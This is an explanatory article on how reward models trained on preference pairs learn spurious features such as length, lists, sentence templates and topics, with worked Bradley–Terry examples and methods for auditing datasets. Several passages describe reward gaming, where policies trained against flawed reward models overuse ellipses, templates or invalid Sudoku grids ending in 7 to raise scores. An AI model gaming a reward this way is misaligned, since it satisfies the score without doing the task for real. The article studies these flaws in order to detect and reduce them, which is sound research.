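# How reward models come to favour sentence patterns and topics: spurious correlations in preference data and how to detect them

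## What a reward model learns from, and what counts as a spurious correlation

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should reflect how good people would judge the answer to be. Almost anyone can say which of two poems they like better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good poem or a helpful explanation. Developers of large language models therefore collect many such comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

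Each comparison in the preference data records which answer was preferred, but not why. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, or to open with a certain kind of sentence, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for that feature alone. Researchers call this problem spurious correlations, shortcuts, or format and style bias. "Implicit semantic bias" is a non-standard term for part of this problem, a learned reliance on a sentence form or topic that nobody specified.

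### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes how teams collect them. An annotator talks with a model, sees two candidate replies and marks the better one, often on a five- or eight-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Teams commonly keep only which answer was preferred and discard how strongly. The annotator may be a contractor, an ordinary chatbot user or, because human labels are expensive, another language model with grading instructions. "Chosen" means only that the annotator judged an answer better than the other one, so both answers in a pair can be wrong.

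To turn pairs into scores, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number, r. They connect these numbers to the labels through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. For a prompt x and answers A and B, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

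The logistic function σ squeezes any difference in scores into the range between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that A would win about 69 of 100 such comparisons. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and the training step moves the two scores towards the opposite order. The formula has no term for quality, so any feature that helps to tell chosen answers from rejected ones will lower the loss.

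The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 also give 0.69. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt (a prompt offset) doesn't change their ranking. For the same reason, whatever the two answers share, such as the subject of the prompt, cancels out when they are compared.

Developers use the finished reward model in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Developers can also use the reward model to filter training data, by generating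 several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring ones.

Filtering can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. Prompt offsets don't affect the first method, which uses only the ranking within each prompt, but they do affect the second, which compares scores across prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the top five answers overall keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another. If a reward model gave high scores to everything on some subject, selecting answers overall would fill the training data with that subject.

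All these uses search for high scores, which is a harsher test of a reward model than predicting labels on held-out data. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with Sudoku grids in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a small classifier on a million completed grids to judge whether a grid was valid. The training set included 500 invalid grids deliberately labelled "valid", and these were the only grids that ended in the digit 7. The classifier was right on 99.3 per cent of held-out grids, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 in a separate test. When the researchers trained a generator using the classifier's output as the reward, about 85 per cent of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15 per cent were valid. A generator that simply imitated the grids labelled "valid", including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7 per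 cent of the time. The models were tiny and the flaw was artificially clean, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about chatbots, but the experiment shows that a classifier can be highly accurate on held-out data and still have an error that ruins a generator trained against it.

### Syntax, style and topic

Besides correctness, the features of an answer that matter here are its syntax (the grammatical form of its sentences), its style (how it presents its content, including length, lists, bold type, tone and vocabulary) and its topic. The answer's topic can differ from the prompt's, as when someone asks about physics and gets an answer about billiards.

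| What differs | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Dust the tin with flour before you add the dough. | Before you add the dough, dust the tin with flour. |
| Style | Dust the tin with flour. | Great question! **Dust the tin** with flour! |
| Topic of the answer | (Asked for a lecture subject) The history of bridges. | (Asked for a lecture subject) The history of beehives. |
| Topic of the prompt | (Asked why dough is flat) The gas has escaped. | (Asked why a tyre is flat) The gas has escaped. |

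The last row could never occur as a preference pair, because its two answers belong to different prompts.

Style is the easiest of these to measure, which is probably one reason so much of the research concerns it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and paragraphing by counting line breaks. Syntax is harder to measure. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences of four to eight tags, which they call syntactic templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have almost no words in common but share one template: determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. About 76 per cent of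 the templates in model-written text also appeared in the models' pretraining data, against 35 per cent for human-written text, and later fine-tuning and RLHF did not remove them. So a template that is frequent in preference data may have come from the models that wrote the answers rather than from the preferences.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) concede in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that syntax and meaning are hard to separate completely. They therefore keep a sentence's template fixed while removing its meaning. "Where is Paris located?" becomes "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and a language model that still replies "France" is probably responding to the sentence form together with the name. They tested ordinary language models, so the result shows that such a shortcut can form but leaves open whether reward models have it.

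### Common, predictive, relied upon

A feature can be common in the preference data without raising the reward model's scores, because two steps link the first to the second and either can fail.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found exclamation marks in 15.4 per cent of chosen answers and 15.9 per cent of rejected ones in a collection of 700,000 preference pairs. Exclamation marks are therefore common in this data but barely help predict which answer won. Length is more informative, because chosen answers averaged 167 words and rejected ones 140.

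You can measure how well a feature predicts the label from the dataset alone, without training a model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for length in *A Long Way to Go*. The longer answer was the chosen one 55.7 per cent of the time in a set of open-domain questions with human labels, 59.6 per cent in technical questions with labels from user votes, and 63.1 per cent in a set of synthetic dialogues. Chance would give 50 per cent. They then trained a reward model on each dataset and computed the correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt, which was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Length predicted the label least well in the open-domain questions, yet the reward model trained on them gave the scores that correlated most strongly with length.

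Even a correlation of 0.72 does not prove that the model relies on length. Longer answers may contain more information, and a model that scored information alone would also tend to score them higher. A model relies on a feature to the extent that its score changes when the feature changes and everything relevant to quality stays the same, so measuring reliance requires an intervention. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the general method, an invariance test, which changes a property that should be irrelevant and checks whether the prediction changes. A natural way to do this for reward models is to compare matched pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. Zhang and colleagues made such pairs by removing a feature, such as bold type, from answers that had it. A model that does not rely on bold type should score the bold version higher about half the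 time.

Counting a feature in the preference data does not always show how a reward model will score it, so the model needs to be tested as well. One reward model trained on the 700,000 pairs scored the version with exclamation marks higher in only 28.5 per cent of matched pairs, counting ties as half, although exclamation marks barely distinguished chosen from rejected answers overall. People may have preferred exclamation marks in some kinds of conversation and not in others, so that the effects cancelled out in the overall counts, or the model may have learned to score them lower in earlier training.

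### When a correlation is spurious

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses a common definition of a spurious attribute, roughly one that predicts the label without tracking the quality of the answer. Some cases fit this definition easily. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) compares two answers to a question about the fastest way to become an electrician in the United States. The chosen answer lists a school diploma, an apprenticeship of four to five years and a licensing exam, in plain sentences. The rejected answer uses numbered lists with sub-points and suggests considering a degree in electrical engineering, which is not the fastest way. A reward model that scored the second answer higher because of its layout would clearly be making a mistake.

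It is harder to say whether lists in general are a spurious feature. A numbered list helps a cook find the next step of a recipe, but it would be badly out of place in a condolence letter. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes that a sound reward should stay the same when non-causal features change, and gives length and stylistic bias as examples. That rule works for the electrician example. If it were applied to every list, though, the reward model could not raise the recipe's score or lower the letter's score for using one. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) raised the same difficulty for text classification, where some features have no bearing on the right label and others affect it but cannot determine it alone. The paper argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks, and that it is wrong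 to demand invariance to those features.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, concludes that statistics alone can't show which correlations are spurious without knowledge of the task. In a toy example of restaurant reviews, reviewers happen to like pizza, so the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with another dish doesn't change the sentence's sentiment. A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting it. If exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb, as in "isn't disappointing", then neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, even though changing either one flips it. Lists could behave the same way. In a dataset with equal numbers of recipes and condolence letters, lists might show no correlation with the chosen answer even though they matter to nearly every choice.

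*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this dependence on context. It takes four answers to the same prompt, each in a different style, and has a language model write a realistic new prompt for each answer that makes it the most suitable of the four. The new prompts must not name the style they call for. A reward model that always ranked the same style first would be right for one prompt in four.

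Some readers simply like lists. Zhang and colleagues found that users voting on a public chatbot-comparison site tended to favour answers with lists and bold type, though less strongly than the language model GPT-4 did when it acted as judge. If people prefer lists, a reward model is not obviously wrong to prefer them too.

Whether a reward model that favours lists has learned a spurious correlation depends on what its developer wants from it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys 287 machine-learning papers and finds that only 12 defined spuriousness causally. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104), and 53 did so because a human would not use it. A reward model that copies readers' liking for lists meets the standard of human-likeness, but it fails the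 standard of relevance whenever the list adds nothing. The developer has to choose the standard that suits the product. A company that makes a voice assistant has no reason to reward lists, because its users cannot see them, while a publisher of repair manuals may want to reward them often. A correlation is therefore spurious relative to a purpose. The feature accompanies the chosen answers in the data, but the developer would not consider it a reason to prefer an answer to the given prompt.

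A developer who shares the readers' taste for lists still has to decide how much to reward them. A policy can change formatting much more easily than substance, as Zhang and colleagues note, so training can turn a mild preference into a habit. Singhal and colleagues take a similar view of length. They accept that it may be a legitimate sign of an informative answer, but object that it crowds out other features.

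### From reward gaming to format, tone and content

Early work studied how a policy responds to a flawed reward. In 2022 Pang and colleagues named three sources of such flaws: systematic labelling mistakes, chance in the selection of examples or annotators, and kinds of text missing from the data. In one of their translation experiments, expert annotators had marked 98.3 per cent of ellipses ("...") as free of error. After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis, while a standard measure of translation quality fell. In another run, the policy overused the word "conduct", putting it in sentences where it made no sense. A year later Singhal and colleagues studied answer length in RLHF. In their tests on open-domain questions, only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. When they replaced the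 reward model with a reward for closeness to a target length, the resulting policy beat its starting point in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. Language models judged those comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. From 2024, researchers suspected more features. Zhang and colleagues added lists, bold type, emojis, links and an affirmative tone, and Deng and Yang (2024) proposed the name "data-induced reward hacking" for cases where correlations in preference data lead a model to optimise the wrong thing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) added needless jargon, which extended the suspected features to word choice and therefore to the content of an answer.

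## Theory: how pairwise training turns a correlation into reward

### A template that outweighs quality

A small example with an exact solution shows how a reward model can learn to reward a sentence template that does not improve an answer. Suppose every label is correct, so the chosen answer is always the better one. The reward model can only estimate from the text which answer is better, and this estimate is right in 70 per cent of pairs. One answer in each pair contains the template. In 80 per cent of pairs that is the better answer, perhaps because the stronger of the two language models that wrote the answers uses the template often. Whether the better answer contains the template is independent of whether the estimate is right.

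The reward model adds a weight w_q to the score of the answer that seems better, and a weight w_t to the score of the answer with the template. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at:

w_q = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

w_t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

Each weight is the log-odds that its clue points to the better answer. This is because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, and by Bayes' rule the log-odds of independent clues add up, as the weights do in the score. You can check this on the pairs where the clues disagree. The template is on the better answer and the estimate is wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 per cent of all pairs, while the template is on the worse answer and the estimate is right in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 per cent. The answer with the template is therefore better in 24 out of 38 disagreements, or 63 per cent, which matches the probability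 the weights give, σ(1.39 − 0.85) = 0.63.

Because 1.39 is more than 0.85, the answer with the template gets the higher score even when the quality estimate favours the other answer. The estimate changes only the size of the score difference.

| Scoring rule | Training accuracy | Training loss | Accuracy once the template is uninformative | Loss once the template is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
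| Fitted weights | 80% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Estimate of quality alone | 70% | 0.61 | 70% | 0.61 |
| Template alone | 80% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Same score for every answer | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |

Training finds the fitted weights because they have the lowest training loss. If the template later appears on the better answer only half the time, accuracy drops from 80 to 50 per cent, while the quality estimate alone would still give 70 per cent. The loss rises above that of a model that gives every answer the same score, because many of the errors score the worse answer well above the better one.

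A better estimate of quality reduces the errors but does not change the template's reward. If the estimate were right 90 per cent of the time, w_q would be about 2.20, and the estimate would outweigh the template whenever the two disagreed. Accuracy would then be 90 per cent whether or not the template was informative, so an accuracy test would not detect the problem. The template would still add 1.39 to the score of any answer that contained it. A policy trained on these scores could increase its reward by using the template in every answer, which is much easier than writing better answers.

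### Mean difference and leakage

The toy case assumes that the two clues err independently. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) allow any number of features with any correlations between them. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they show that the ordinary reward-model loss is a special case of theirs when scores are weighted sums of features. The version below uses that special case, with one quality feature and one spurious feature.

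For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. Call the difference in quality c and the difference in the spurious feature s. The loss for the pair is −log σ(w_c·c + w_s·s). While score differences are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. With that approximation, the average gradient is zero when:

E[c²]·w_c + E[cs]·w_s = 2·E[c]

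E[cs]·w_c + E[s²]·w_s = 2·E[s]

Here E stands for the average over the preference data. Solving for the spurious weight gives:

w_s = 2 · (E[c²]·E[s] − E[cs]·E[c]) / (E[c²]·E[s²] − E[cs]²)

Two properties of the data can make this weight nonzero. One is the mean difference E[s], which is positive when chosen answers have more of the spurious feature than rejected ones. The other is E[cs], the average product of the two differences, which is their covariance if you list the two answers of each pair in random order. Moya and colleagues call the effect of E[cs] leakage. They prove that if either quantity is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it vanishes only if the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly.

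The leakage term has a minus sign, so leakage can lower a feature's reward, even though *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes it as spurious features inheriting the predictive signal of quality. If E[s] is zero and E[cs] is positive, the formula gives the feature a negative weight. This happens when better answers contain the feature more often but chosen answers do not, so at equal quality, the chosen answers must contain it less often. A feature can therefore be equally common in chosen and rejected answers and still lower the score. This might explain the exclamation marks that Zhang and colleagues studied, which barely distinguished chosen from rejected answers but lowered the reward in most matched pairs. Confirming this would require showing that the better answers in that dataset used more exclamation marks.

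The approximation is fairly rough for the toy case, where E[c] is 0.4, E[s] is 0.6, E[cs] is 0.24, and E[c²] and E[s²] are both 1. The formula gives w_s ≈ 1.07 and w_c ≈ 0.54, while the exact values are 1.39 and 0.85, so it ranks the weights correctly but underestimates both. Moya and colleagues saw the same underestimate in simulations once score differences became large, because the logistic curve flattens and larger weights are needed to produce the same change in probability.

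The formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs. Moya and colleagues split the performance lost in deployment into two parts. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The other part comes from a change in the data, which makes the best weights for the training pairs wrong for the new ones. More pairs from the same source reduce only the estimation error. In one of their simulations, the spurious features' correlation with preference reversed at test time. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on data like the training data rose a little, while accuracy on the reversed data levelled off just below chance.

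Relying on the correlation does no harm if it persists in deployment. In the toy case, using the template even raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. This is less reassuring for a reward model than for an ordinary classifier, because training a policy on the reward model's scores can break the correlation. Once the policy uses the template in bad answers as well as good ones, the template no longer distinguishes them.

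### When the spurious weight is zero

The two terms always cancel under the standard textbook assumptions about preference data, although the word "generically" suggests that they cancel only by a rare coincidence.

In the textbook case, annotators make random errors, but their probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the quality of the two answers and follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The reward model measures quality perfectly and can represent these probabilities. Predicting them minimises the expected loss, so the best weight for the template is zero, however often the template accompanies good answers.

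Swapping two numbers turns the toy case into the textbook case. The model's estimate now always identifies the better answer, while annotators choose the better answer only 70 per cent of the time. The template is still on the better answer in 80 per cent of pairs, so it is on the chosen answer in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent, which makes E[s] 0.24. E[c] is still 0.4, E[cs] is now 0.6, and the numerator is 0.24 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.

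| | Toy case | Textbook case |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators choose the better answer | 100% | 70% |
| The model's estimate picks the better answer | 70% | 100% |
| The template is on the better answer | 80% | 80% |
| The template is on the chosen answer | 80% | 62% |
| Weight on quality | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Weight on the template | 1.39 | 0 |

The template helps to predict the label when the model's estimate of quality contains errors, because it supplies information that the estimate lacks. If only the annotators make errors, the template doesn't help, because the estimate already includes everything that influenced the label. Counting templates in the textbook data would show that the template predicts the chosen answer in 62 per cent of pairs, even though the reward model doesn't reward it.

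(If annotators and model were both perfect, no finite weights would minimise the loss. Gradient descent would increase the weight on quality without limit while the template's weight settled near 0.69, so the template would count for less and less in comparison.)

The theorem of Moya and colleagues makes four assumptions: features divide into quality features and spurious ones, changing a spurious feature while holding quality fixed leaves people's preferences unchanged, score differences are small, and no feature is redundant. These assumptions do not rule out the textbook case, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that a given reward model relies on a spurious feature. For that to happen, the textbook case must also fail to hold.

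An imperfect estimate of quality is probably the most common reason. It is much harder to tell whether medical advice is sound or a proof is valid than to detect a sentence form. A second possibility is that annotators like the template for its own sake. This contradicts the assumption that preferences ignore spurious features, though Moya and colleagues give the example of annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers when the content is equally good. In one of their simulations, the annotators respond to the spurious features directly. A model that learns to reward those features then correctly predicts what the annotators prefer, and a developer who objects to the result is objecting to the annotators' taste. The score might also have the wrong mathematical form. If more detail helps only up to a point but the model can only represent its benefit as linear, a correlated feature can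 partly make up for the misfit.

Stopping training too early can also leave a reward for the template that longer training would remove. When all weights start at zero, each first moves in proportion to its feature's mean difference. In the textbook example, these differences are 0.4 for quality and 0.24 for the template, so the template gains weight from the first step. It becomes superfluous only as the weight on quality grows. With the straight-line approximation, the template's weight rises to about 0.19, when the weight on quality is about 0.49, and then falls back to zero. A run that ended near that peak would still reward the template.

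Moya and colleagues simulated the textbook case with 10,000 pairs, five quality features and five correlated spurious ones. The overall weight on the spurious features overshot and then slowly fell, as this account predicts. After 15,000 steps it was still above the value from their formula. They attribute the gap to score differences too large for the approximation. With unlimited data and training time, the exact solution gives the spurious features zero weight, so sampling noise and unfinished training may explain some of the remaining weight.

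Their experiment with a real language model is closer to the toy case. They generated descriptions of hotels and labelled the better one in each pair according to a hidden utility, which depended on factors such as price, distance and star rating. Irrelevant details, such as the age of the building and the number of employees, were correlated with utility in the training pairs. A small Llama model trained with DPO picked the better hotel in 92 per cent of new pairs of the same kind, 74 per cent when the details were uncorrelated with utility, and 64 per cent when the correlation was reversed. Since 64 per cent is still above chance, the irrelevant details influenced the model's choices less completely than the template does in the toy case. The correlation in the training data was almost perfect, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary preference data.

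### Topic enters through the mix of prompts

Unlike a template, a prompt's topic is not rewarded directly, because both answers in a pair share it and it cancels out of the comparison. A reward model that adds ten points to every answer to a coding prompt fits the preference data exactly as well as one that doesn't, so no number of pairs can show which is right. The feature "the prompt is about coding" has the same value for both answers, so its difference is always zero and its weight never receives a gradient.

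This is an advantage of comparisons over ratings. Suppose people rated single answers with stars, and coding answers averaged 4.5 stars while counselling answers averaged 3.5. A template common in coding answers would correlate with high ratings even if it didn't affect how anyone rated an answer, and a model fitted to the ratings could learn to reward it. Pairs prevent this because both answers respond to the same prompt. If the chosen answer has the template half the time in coding and half the time in counselling, it has the template half the time overall, whatever the share of each topic.

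Topic does matter when people like the template in one subject and not in another. Take 1,000 pairs in which exactly one answer has the template. Of these, 900 are about coding, and people choose the answer with the template in 80 per cent of them. The other 100 are about counselling, where they choose it in only 40 per cent. Over all pairs the template wins 720 + 40 = 760 times. A model with a single weight for the template will set it to:

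ln(0.76 / 0.24) ≈ 1.15

The model then rewards the template in counselling too, where most people prefer the answer without it. The average loss on the counselling pairs is 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same score. With a separate weight for counselling, ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41, the loss would be 0.67.

A large reward model could learn separate weights, since the feature "contains the template and answers a counselling question" does differ between the two answers. But this would reduce the average loss over all 1,000 pairs only from 0.55 to 0.52, because 90 per cent of the pairs are about coding. Experiments are needed to show how far real reward models make such distinctions.

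The weight also depends on which prompts the developer collected, even if people's preferences stay the same. If coding made up a quarter of the pairs, the template would win exactly half of all pairs and get no weight. If coding made up less than a quarter, the model would penalise the template everywhere, including in coding answers, where people choose it four times out of five.

An answer's topic can earn reward in the same way as a template if the two answers in a pair differ in topic, as with the lectures on bridges and beehives. If annotators chose beehives more often, or if better writers happened to write about them, training would lower the loss by giving positive weight to mentions of beehives.

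### How reward spreads to similar texts

So far each feature has had its own weight. Instead of a list of features, a real reward model computes an internal vector h of perhaps several thousand numbers from the prompt and answer. Its output layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is the inner product u·h, where u is the vector of weights. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) derives how one training step on one pair changes the score of a text that is not in the pair.

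Write h₊ for the vector of the chosen answer and h₋ for that of the rejected one. If the step updates only the output layer, it changes the weights by:

change in u = η · g · (h₊ − h₋)

Here η is the learning rate, and g = σ(r₋ − r₊) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore cause larger updates. The score of any other text, with vector h, changes by:

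change in score = η · g · h·(h₊ − h₋)

The text's score rises if its vector is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's vector than with the rejected answer's, and falls if the reverse is true. This can happen even if the text shares no words with either answer.

Suppose each answer is represented by two numbers, the first for quality and the second for the template. The chosen answer is (1.0, 1.0) and the rejected one is (0.6, 0), so the difference is (0.4, 1.0). If η · g is 0.1, the update adds 0.104 points to the score of a poor text with the template, (0.1, 1.0), but only 0.040 to that of a good text without it, (1.0, 0). The annotator may have chosen the answer purely for its quality, but the two answers differed more in the template, so the template received more of the reward. A feature that the underlying language model represents strongly therefore has an advantage from the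 start. Later pairs can correct this if they include good answers without the template and poor answers with it.

The same formula shows how whole topics can gain or lose points even though no pair rewards the prompt's topic. Whatever the vectors of two answers have in common cancels in h₊ − h₋. But if the internal direction for the template overlaps with the direction for coding, each step that rewards the template also raises the scores of coding answers in general, including those without the template. Their order stays the same, so the change doesn't affect accuracy within prompts and is visible only when comparing scores across prompts.

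Razin and colleagues derived the formula assuming that the internal vectors stay fixed. In normal training the whole network changes, which adds terms that depend on its architecture and are hard to interpret. They trained all the parameters in their experiments, and the results still matched the predictions.

Their main subject is the contrast with implicit reward models. DPO trains a language model directly on preference pairs, and the trained model also defines a reward, β log(π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt)). Here π is the trained model's probability for the answer, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a fixed constant. An ordinary, explicit reward model can use the same data and loss and differ only in how it computes the score.

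That difference ties the reward to particular words. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. If training makes "Certainly" more likely at the start of an answer, other openings, including "Absolutely", have to become less likely. In Razin and colleagues' formula for implicit models, each pair of tokens from the two texts has its own coefficient. It is positive if the tokens are the same and tends to be negative if they are different but each would have been likely in the other's place. So a training step that raises the reward for one phrasing can lower it for a paraphrase.

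They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers agreeing and four rejected answers disagreeing, then trained explicit and implicit reward models using four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the implicit models had nearly reversed the intended preference on the new wording.

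That test was extreme, with only eight distinct answers, so Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic one. They trained six language models with one to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. The explicit models were consistently more accurate on the original test answers and usually more accurate on the reworded ones, although rewording lowered their accuracy too. Razin and colleagues attribute their lead on the original answers to wording as well, because those answers resembled the training answers in meaning but used different words. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds of model, the implicit models did as well or better.

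Explicit reward models look better in this comparison, but the property that helps them with paraphrases could hurt them with syntactic templates, which many different words can fill. An implicit model trained on many pairs in which "Certainly" wins may reward that word and little else. If an explicit model's internal vectors represent the sentence form itself, training on a few hundred pairs could raise the scores of all texts with that form, whatever their words and subject. This is an extrapolation from Razin and colleagues' formula, as they did not test templates.

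The contrast also limits how far the analysis of mean difference and leakage applies. Moya and colleagues assume a fixed set of features for each complete answer. This assumption fits an explicit reward model with fixed internal vectors quite well, but fits a language model trained with DPO less well because its reward depends on every token. The hotel experiment still shows that such a language model can pick up spurious features too.

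### What preference data can identify

In the toy case, the reward model's predictions are statistically correct. Someone who knows only the estimate of quality and which answer has the template should bet on the answer with the template, at odds of four to one. But training a policy uses these odds to predict how people's preferences would change if an answer were rewritten, and adding the template to an answer in the toy case would not make anyone like it more. The loss measures only how well the model predicts preferences between existing answers, not the effect of rewriting them.

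For this reason, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment: a Causal Perspective*, treat reward modelling as a problem of causal inference. Preference data are usually observational. They record which of two existing answers was preferred, and nobody varied one feature at a time. Predicting preferences between new answers therefore requires assumptions about how the data were generated, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compare with how developers commonly collect preferences.

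One such assumption is overlap (also called positivity), which requires that the data contain enough different combinations of features. The appendix of the paper by Moya and colleagues gives an example without overlap. Five items are described by three useful features and a spurious one, and one useful feature and the spurious feature always differ together in the comparisons. The true weights of these two features are 0.1 and 0, but the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so 0.05 and 0.05 fit equally well, as do −5 and 5.1. Gradient descent that starts from zero updates both weights equally and ends with half the reward on each feature. A few comparisons in which only one of the two features differs would provide the evidence needed to separate the weights, which no number of comparisons of the same kind could do.

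Features of real texts rarely coincide so perfectly, but near-coincidences cause a milder form of the same problem. If only 1 per cent of pairs separate a template from the quality that normally accompanies it, nearly all the evidence about whether people care about the template or the quality has to come from those pairs.

Another assumption is that no unrecorded factor influences both which answers people compare and which one they choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point to users' characteristics as a possible confounder. Suppose, in the coding and counselling example, that annotators write their own prompts and choose the template in 80 per cent of coding pairs and 40 per cent of counselling pairs. Perhaps everyone agrees that the template suits code and not counselling. Or perhaps programmers, who write most of the coding prompts, like the template in any subject, while the people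 who write counselling prompts dislike it in any subject. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but they imply different preferences for a programmer asking for personal advice. A reward model that learned a separate weight for each topic would be right under the first explanation and wrong for that programmer under the second. Recording who labelled each pair would help only if some people labelled both kinds. A developer could settle the question by assigning prompts to annotators at random.

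Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore argue for targeted interventions in how developers collect preferences. For a template, the most direct intervention is to write two versions of an answer that differ only in the template and ask people to choose between them. In the toy case they would split evenly, and adding many such pairs to the training data would lower the template's weight. Moya and colleagues' proposal for tie training is based on this idea. Somebody still has to judge that the two versions are equally good, and participants in a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the proposal, agreed that this limits the method. If the best available judgement is a careful assessment of how good an answer looks, such pairs can reduce reliance on cruder signs of quality, but they can't correct errors in that assessment.

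## Auditing preference datasets for patterns that predict the chosen answer

Researchers can check preference data for spurious correlations before training a reward model on it. They need a list of features and a way to tell which answer in each pair has more of each feature. The simplest audits start with features that researchers already suspect. For example, Zhang and colleagues counted bold type and emojis, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* includes an audit of the data used to train the Skywork reward models. This approach can't find a bias that nobody suspected, so other researchers have tried to derive the list from the data.

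### Deriving the features from the data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first pass each answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, here of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each pair, they subtract answer B's vector from answer A's. Whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels, as it does in the Bradley–Terry formula.

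They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that approximates each difference e as a weighted sum of 32 fixed directions:

e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Training adjusts the directions to make the approximation as close as possible while keeping only about four of the 32 weights nonzero in an average pair. Because each pair uses so few weights, each direction tends to represent one recurring kind of difference, such as the use of emojis. A positive weight means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative weight means that B has more. This stage does not use the preference labels.

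To name each direction, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs with large weights and ask it for a short description of how the two answers in a pair differ, such as "mentions environmental sustainability". They then check the description by having a second model, GPT-5-mini, judge which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. They keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the weights.

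The labels come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates α, β and γ. If β is positive, the answer with more of the feature tends to be chosen when both answers are the same length. Apart from the constant α, this is a Bradley–Terry reward model with only two features.

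Movva and colleagues report most results as a change in win rate, which is how often answer A wins when A has more of the feature minus how often A wins when B has more. They shuffle the order of the two answers at random, so a change of −31 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5 per cent of the time and loses 65.5 per cent, when the answers are equally long. A reward model with no other information would give such a feature a weight of ln(34.5 / 65.5), or about −0.64.

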